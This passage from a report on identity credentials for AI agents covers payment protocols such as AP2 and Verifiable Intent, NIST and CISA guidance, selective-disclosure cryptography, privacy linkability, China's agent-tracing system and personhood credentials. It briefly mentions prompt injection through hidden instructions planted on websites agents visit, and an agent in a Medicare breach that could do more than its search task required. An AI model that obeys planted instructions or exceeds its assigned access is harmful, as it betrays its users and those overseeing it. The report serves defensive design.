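| State in late 2026 | In production | Agent Pay is in production, and Verifiable Intent is a specification under development | Version 0.2, with sample programs |

The entries on stopping an agent are partly inferred from who controls the registers and tokens. In Verifiable Intent and AP2, the user's grant also expires. AP2 recommends the shortest practical lifetime, and the open mandate in its example lasts one hour.

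None of the three uses the W3C's credential format. FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks AP2 payments, notes that publicity for AP2's first version described its mandates as W3C verifiable credentials, but version 0.2 specifies SD-JWT. An SD-JWT is a signed document in which the issuer replaces some claims with hashes, so the holder can choose which claims to reveal. Mastercard says it will integrate Verifiable Intent with verifiable credentials "over time".

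Despite the change of format, an AP2 mandate is still a set of signed claims that a stranger can check, and it serves the same purpose as the pump maker's spending credential. But a supplier with software for W3C credentials would need different software to read it.

### How much are people using them?

GLEIF says the card networks' systems are in production but doesn't say how many purchases they have handled. Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards. His World Economic Forum article, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), describes real deployments but "hesitation every time the stakes get high enough to matter". It also quotes estimates that agents could handle $3–5 trillion of transactions a year by 2030. These forecasts are not evidence of current use, and FIDO has an interest in the market for agent standards.

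In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) compared public data on software projects as of 19 November, including downloads and recent code changes. The most announced projects were often not the most used. Web Bot Auth had the most downloads of any effort to identify agents, and it uses neither DIDs nor verifiable credentials. It also does less than they do, because it identifies the agent that sent a request but not the person it acts for or what that person authorised.

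Edwards runs two decentralized identity companies and would presumably have preferred a different result, which makes this one more believable. But downloads are a rough measure, because one developer's automated tests can download a package hundreds of times, while a large payment company may need to download it only once.

### Company systems, health care and public services

Companies already give identities to agents on their own systems, but seldom as verifiable credentials. Shaping Tomorrow's *Identity Before Capability* (2026) cites agent identity products from Okta and Microsoft, two large suppliers of login systems. *Back to the Future* (August 2026), an article from the US standards institute NIST, reports that many vendors are building registers and permission systems for agents. It recommends familiar tools, mainly SPIFFE and OAuth. The payments company Block already uses both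 in production.

Many users simply give the agent their own password. NIST says this has quickly become common, both at work and at home. NIST expects consumer agents to be the harder problem, because a business has almost no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may not be able to distinguish the agent from the customer.

In health care, agent credentials seem to exist only as proposals. The telemedicine agent in South and colleagues' paper is hypothetical. NIST says it is especially important to establish who did what with health records, but it doesn't describe a working system.

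The EU's digital identity wallets are for citizens, and its proposed business wallets are not yet law. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European wallet project, see the citizens' wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. A wallet could, for example, hold the user credential that signs an AP2 mandate. The plan is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a public office accepts agents this way. GLEIF's mandate credential for company agents has not yet been piloted either.

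### What official bodies ask for

In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that consists mostly of questions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need, how to link its actions to a human's approval, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

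The planned project would test existing standards and produce a practical guide. The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, the Model Context Protocol and two for managing accounts and permissions. W3C verifiable credentials are not on the list, although Booth and colleagues invite other suggestions. They limit the first phase to agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. To the supplier, Agent-31 is an outside agent from an untrusted source, so the first guide will probably not help with its order.

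*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's August article, which draws on these responses, advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, linked to the user or system that runs it, with short-lived credentials and narrow permissions. It also warns against asking humans to approve too much, because people who see constant requests start to click "allow" without reading them. This is also a problem for AP2's user-present mode, where a manager who approves thirty orders a day on a trusted surface may not notice that one has the wrong address.

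Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. As quoted by GLEIF, the framework keeps the existing principles of transparency, accountability and fairness, but requires them to be "translated into practice for Agents". It also calls for meaningful human control throughout an agent's life. These principles support keeping a clear record of who authorised an agent, but they don't specify which credential a supplier should accept.

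The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies similarly recommend treating each agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

FIDO is best known for passkeys, which replace passwords with cryptographic keys, and it now has two working groups on agents and payments. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to it. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, sees the two as complementary because AP2 sets out how the parties communicate a user's consent and Verifiable Intent provides evidence of it. In August, NIST described FIDO's work on linking agents' keys to users as still in its early phases.

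These documents differ in legal force:

| Document or rule | What it calls for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper | Comments on a possible project | Nobody |
| NIST's August article | Separate identities, short-lived credentials and narrow permissions | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | Accountability and meaningful human control | Nobody by itself, though existing laws still apply |
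| Advice from CISA and its partners | A distinct identity and limited privileges for each agent | Nobody by itself |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | Signed evidence of what the user authorised | Companies that agree to use them |
| Visa's and Mastercard's programmes | Approval or registration of agents | Participants, through their contracts |
| EU payment law | Strong authentication of customers for many electronic payments | Payment companies in the EU |

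A shop that ignores AP2 breaks no law, even though the specification uses the word "must" throughout. Following a specification doesn't guarantee compliance with the law either. Mastercard states that Verifiable Intent refers to EU payment rules only for information, and doesn't claim that it satisfies them. A bank would still have to decide whether a limit that the manager signed on Monday counts as strong authentication for a payment on Tuesday.

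### Will the schemes accept one another's credentials?

AP2 and Verifiable Intent are the most likely to work together. Both use SD-JWT, put the agent's public key in the user's grant, and link the order to the payment with a hash. Google helped develop both, and the same association now looks after them. Visa and Mastercard both use Web Bot Auth, so a shop could probably check signatures from either network's agents with much the same code.

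A shared format lets the supplier read a credential, but the supplier still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. Visa's approval of agent-31 doesn't commit Mastercard to approving it.

The schemes could also describe the same limit in different ways. Suppose one scheme has a rule for "no more than €5,000 in total before Friday" and another has only a limit per purchase. AP2 software must reject any limit it doesn't understand, and it must match the name and version of each mandate exactly. This is safe, but a small difference in wording could force the manager to go back to approving every order by hand. Kaushik names such differences as one of the main things standardisation should prevent.

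EMVCo has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would let merchants, banks and networks find out what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Ant International, a payments company, is working with Visa and Mastercard to make their protocols compatible, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

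New schemes keep appearing. OpenAI and Stripe developed a commerce protocol for ChatGPT. In October 2026, Meta and the software company Sierra were developing another open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one.

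This seems right, but most merchants may hardly notice. AP2 lets a merchant have a payment processor do its checks, and Stripe and Shopify are involved in both Visa's protocol and the Meta project. A small supplier would probably use whatever its processor supports, much as it accepts several brands of card through one terminal. The supplier might then never see which agents and issuers its processor has chosen to trust.

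Card networks will find it harder to share liability than software. AP2 and Verifiable Intent both produce evidence for a dispute, but neither sets out how to resolve one. If Mastercard accepted an agent because Visa had approved it, and the agent turned out to be fraudulent, the two networks would need to have agreed in advance who would repay the customer. Until they agree on this, each has a good reason to keep its own register.

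## What do agent credentials cost in privacy and access?

If card networks accepted one another's credentials, an agent could use one identifier at thousands of shops, but those shops could then all recognise it. An identifier reused across services is linkable, meaning that anyone with records from several services can tell which entries belong to the same agent.

### What separate records reveal

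Suppose the pump maker's purchasing manager also has a personal agent, agent-77, which uses the same DID everywhere. In one week, four services make these records of it:

| Service | Its record of `did:example:agent-77` |
|---|---|
| Flight search site | Wanted a seat to Rotterdam on Thursday for under €200, with space for medical supplies |
| Online pharmacy | Compared prices for insulin |
| Job board | Asked about a post as head of purchasing in Rotterdam |
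| The pump maker's leave system | Booked Thursday off for the purchasing manager |

Only the leave system has the manager's name. But anyone who combined the four records would learn that the manager probably has diabetes and is looking for another job.

The example is adapted from Flanagan, who contrasts visiting several airline websites with asking an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and allows for a secret job interview. Browsing records show which pages someone opened, and trackers have to infer why. An agent's requests can reveal the person's goal, their constraints and the decisions they were willing to delegate. Flanagan also mentions people looking for affordable housing or working out whether they can retire, and people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. In the last case, using an agent at all could reveal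 something about a person's health.

Companies have secrets too. If agent-31 asked five suppliers for high-temperature seals and the suppliers compared records, they might guess that the pump maker had won a large contract, and raise their prices.

Leaving names out of the records protects privacy only partially. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's actions can reveal its principal, for example when it books one household's appointments or trades one firm's stock. Chan and colleagues add that leaked logs could help attackers pick valuable targets. Attackers would also learn from the logs which websites an agent visits often, and therefore where to plant hidden instructions.

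Some identity systems create further records. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks of an agent's state can reveal its progress on a task and its operating patterns, and leave this problem to future work. In BAID, the system by Lin and colleagues, anyone can look up which agents belong to the same owner, though not the owner's name. Ramil and colleagues give an agent a partial identity in each domain and define its "total identity" as the union of them all. That union could help an auditor, but it would also let someone profile the agent's owner.

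### A different identifier for each service

The simplest defence is for agent-77's software to create a new key pair and DID for each service. The pharmacy and the job board would then share no identifier. South and colleagues suggest a coarser separation, in which an assistant has one credential for work and another for private life. Services could then refuse requests that mix the two, such as a request to use work documents to fill in a personal form.

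Each new DID needs its own credential, so the issuer has more to sign and can still link the DIDs. The agent's wallet would also have to enforce one spending limit across all the credentials.

Separate identifiers would, in any case, do little to stop agent-31's suppliers from matching their records. The suppliers need to know which company will pay them, so they could use the pump maker's name instead.

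### Hiding the officer's name

An agent can also reveal fewer claims. Suppose the pump maker wants the spending credential to record which officer approved it, but doesn't want every supplier to see the name. It could use SD-JWT, the format that Mastercard and Google chose for their payment credentials. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, set out the method, which would work like this:

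1. For each claim that the agent may hide, the pump maker creates a disclosure. This contains a random number called a salt, the claim's name and its value. Here, *d*₁ = (salt₁, "spendingLimit", "€5,000 in total") and *d*₂ = (salt₂, "approvedBy", "Eva Brandt").
2. The pump maker hashes each disclosure, puts only the hashes in the credential and signs it.
3. It sends agent-31 the credential and both disclosures.
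4. Agent-31 sends the supplier the credential and *d*₁, but keeps *d*₂. It also signs the supplier's random number, the supplier's name and a hash of what it is sending.
5. The supplier checks both signatures. It then computes *H*(*d*₁) and confirms that the result is in the credential.

In simplified form, the signed credential looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "did:example:pumpmaker",
  "exp": "(end of Thursday)",
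  "cnf": "(agent-31's public key)",
  "_sd_alg": "sha-256",
  "_sd": ["(hash of d1)", "(hash of d2)"]
}
```

The supplier knows that the limit is €5,000. It can see a second hash, but not that this hash stands for Eva Brandt. If agent-31 changed the limit in *d*₁, its hash would no longer match.

The salt prevents guessing, just as the random element in an AP2 order does. Without it, a supplier could hash the names of all 40 managers on the pump maker's website and look for a match. With a random 128-bit salt, the supplier would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ inputs for each name.

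The issuer decides which claims the holder can hide. It can also add decoy hashes, so a supplier can't tell how many claims the credential contains. But a supplier can refuse any order unless the agent discloses everything, and a small customer may have to comply.

### Unlinkable proofs

Although SD-JWT can hide the officer's name, agent-31 still shows every supplier the same signature, hashes and public key. Any of these would let suppliers match their records. The pump maker could instead issue a batch of single-use credentials, each with a new key and new salts. Suppliers then couldn't link the credentials by these values, but the pump maker still could.

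*The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid batches. The issuer signs a set of claims with one signature, which the holder never shows to anyone. For each verifier, the holder computes a new zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on the claims it reveals. The proof can include the verifier's random number and domain to prevent replay. Two proofs from one signature look like unrelated random data, so two services can't tell from the proofs alone that they dealt with the same agent. Otsuka and colleagues call this property transaction unlinkability.

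A service may have a good reason to recognise a returning agent, such as enforcing a ban. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) proposes an extension to BBS for verifiers that need to do this.

A large quantum computer could forge BBS signatures, but the claims hidden by earlier proofs would stay hidden. An issuer that replaced BBS with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, would be safer from forgery but would lose the unlinkable proofs.

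### What still leaks

Even a perfect proof travels with other information:

| Clue | How it links records | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rare issuer | If an issuer has three customers, its public key almost identifies the agent | Choose an issuer with many holders |
| An unusual claim | Few agents have a limit of exactly €4,870 | Prove only that the limit covers the order |
| A repeated signature or key | Two services find the same value in their records | Use single-use credentials or BBS |
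| A status entry | "Entry 412" in a named list is as distinctive as a DID | Use short-lived credentials with no status entry |
| Timing | A flight search and a hotel search arrive two seconds apart | Delay some requests |
| Network, payment or delivery details | The same address or card appears at each service | Use a relay, payment tokens or a collection point |

Status checks can also reveal information to the issuer. When the pharmacy downloads a status list from the issuer's server, the issuer learns that the pharmacy is probably dealing with one of the issuer's credential holders, but not which one.

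Several attributes together can narrow down which agent holds a credential, even when many agents share each one. Suppose an issuer has 20,000 holders, of which one in 100 has the same spending limit as agent-31 and one in 50 has the same expiry date. If the two are independent, only 20,000 ÷ (100 × 50) = 4 agents share both. Zero-knowledge proofs can also help here. Lin and colleagues note that such proofs can show someone is at least 18 without revealing a date of birth. A similar proof could show that agent-31's limit is at least €3,800.

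### Who holds the name?

A flight search site may not need to know who manages an agent, but if the agent commits fraud, someone has to be able to find out. An intermediary could hold the manager's name and reveal it only under set conditions. Chan and colleagues compare this intermediary to an internet provider, which can share a customer's details with criminal investigators. They leave open who may ask for the name and on what grounds.

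China has built a national system of this kind, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. As He and colleagues describe it, the system works as follows for individuals:

1. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once, including their face. It then gives the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number without the name.
2. The person registers each agent's public key with the center. The center issues a credential which states that a verified person stands behind the agent.
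3. Services that require accountability check a fresh presentation for each call and keep a record of it, but don't learn the name.
4. To trace an agent, a legal authority compels the center to hand over the reference number, then compels the ministry to match it to a name.

A thief who stole one body's database would get either names or agents, but not both. But both bodies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops it from compelling both. Neither body notifies the person, and no overseer can currently audit a whole trace, because that would require both halves. The center can also see which agents belong to the same person and cut them all off at the request of authorised agencies. It isn't settled which agencies qualify or how a person could appeal.

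He and his colleagues helped build and run the system, so their account isn't independent, but they state these weaknesses openly. They also concede that someone could pay a stranger to pass the identity check and then register any number of agents in the stranger's name. A victim can't look up the person responsible and has to rely on the authorities to start a trace.

A cryptographic alternative divides the power to trace among *n* bodies, and at least *k* of them must cooperate to identify anyone. With *k* = 3 and *n* = 5, two corrupt bodies could not identify anyone on their own. This resists abuse better, but the state would probably appoint all five.

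### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that a real person is behind an agent without naming the person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which an issuer, such as a tax office, gives each person at most one credential. The holder uses a different pseudonym with each service, and the services and the issuer cannot use the credential to link these pseudonyms, even by working together.

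An online marketplace could require a personhood credential from every agent that trades there. If an agent cheated, the marketplace would suspend its principal's pseudonym, and the principal couldn't use the same credential to open another account. With five issuers and a limit of three accounts per credential, one person could have at most 15 accounts. This would allow some abuse, but far less than thousands of fake accounts would. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers so that no single institution controls who counts as a person.

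People might still sell or lend their credentials, so holders would have to renew them or prove their identity again from time to time. A victim also can't sue a pseudonym. A personhood credential wouldn't help the supplier much either, because the pump maker that owes it money is a company.

These arrangements require trust in different parties:

| Arrangement | Who can name the principal | Whom one must trust |
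|---|---|---|
| Named credential | Every verifier | Every verifier, to protect the name |
| Single intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary, to refuse improper requests and keep its records safe |
| China's two-agency system | A legal authority that compels both agencies | The agencies, not to combine their records improperly, and the courts, to restrain the state |
| Threshold system | Any *k* of the *n* bodies together | Enough of the bodies that fewer than *k* would collude |
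| Personhood credential | Nobody, from the credential alone | The issuer, to admit each person only once, and the software, to keep the pseudonyms separate |

He and colleagues suggest choosing between user-held credentials and a state-run system based on whether the state or companies pose the greater threat to the principal. They advise against a state-run system wherever the courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing.

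### Who could lose access?

A service that accepts only agents with credentials also excludes people who can't get credentials. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may find it particularly hard to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics.

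A voluntary scheme could eventually exclude much the same people. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy principals to verify their agents, which may lead others to suspect any unverified agent. Registration is also voluntary in China's system, but pressure to register will grow as more services require it.

Credential requirements could also exclude small developers. Suppose a student runs an open-source agent on a home computer. A service that demanded hardware attestation and a security audit would turn the student away, however harmless the agent was. At the server prices in Jin and colleagues' experiment, the enclave alone would cost about $140 a month. An audit would probably cost much more, but a large platform could spread that cost over millions of customers.

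Strict identity rules can allow self-hosted agents. In the Chinese system, agents run on the principal's own computer, phone or cloud server, but they need a connector from the State Information Center. Requiring proof of the principal's identity disadvantages small developers less than requiring a big platform's approval.

Large platforms could also use credentials to keep out competitors, because whoever controls the list of accepted issuers controls which agents may operate. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and buys without showing its user an advertisement threatens some business models. A shop could refuse such agents for commercial reasons, call the refusal a security measure, and admit only its own assistant.

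*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a legal right for account holders to use an agent. The account holder would remain the platform's customer and could withdraw the agent's permission at any time. The agent could do only what the account already allowed. A platform could presumably still demand proof that the account holder had authorised the agent, but it couldn't exclude agents only because it preferred human visitors. Courts would have to decide which security requirements were reasonable.

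Credentials can also widen access. Many websites ban whole classes of bots by name. South and colleagues argue that a site meant for people could instead admit agents that act for a verified person.

### The case for identification

Anonymous agents make some frauds easier. Chan and colleagues cite a man who took millions of dollars from Spotify by using fake accounts to stream music he had generated with AI. Adler and colleagues mention a 2017 US government consultation on internet rules that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. More capable agents could make both kinds of abuse easier.

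Monitoring, reputation and technical safeguards all help, but He and colleagues argue that none of them gives a victim someone to sue. That requires a reliable way to trace the harmful action to a particular person or company.

The fraud cases are a good reason to limit how many accounts each person can have, which a personhood credential can do without names. Recourse is a better reason to require names, but it matters less when the seller has been paid in advance. Chan and colleagues warn that identification can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that it may not suit every use of agents.

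### Matching identity to the stakes

A service could ask for more identification as the possible harm increases:

| What the agent does | Main risk | Reasonable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public prices | Too much traffic | Anonymous access, with a limit on requests |
| Buys a €40 gasket in advance | A disputed payment | No name for the seller, though the payment company may need one |
| Posts reviews or claims free trials | Many fake accounts | A pseudonym backed by a personhood credential |
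| Sells used goods to strangers | Fraud | A pseudonym, with an intermediary holding the name |
| Orders €3,800 worth of seals on credit | An unpaid invoice | The company's name, but not the officer's |
| Requests medical records | Giving them to the wrong person | The patient's name and proof that the agent may act for them |

"Anonymous" here means anonymous to the service the agent is using. Financial companies in most countries have to identify their customers, so a bank may know who owns an agent even when the service doesn't.

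An agent can do more than its task requires. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach, for example, had only a low-risk search to do. A service should therefore limit what an anonymous agent can reach, and ask for identification only when the agent tries to do something riskier. Agent-31 could then browse the supplier's catalogue anonymously and give the pump maker's name when it placed the order.
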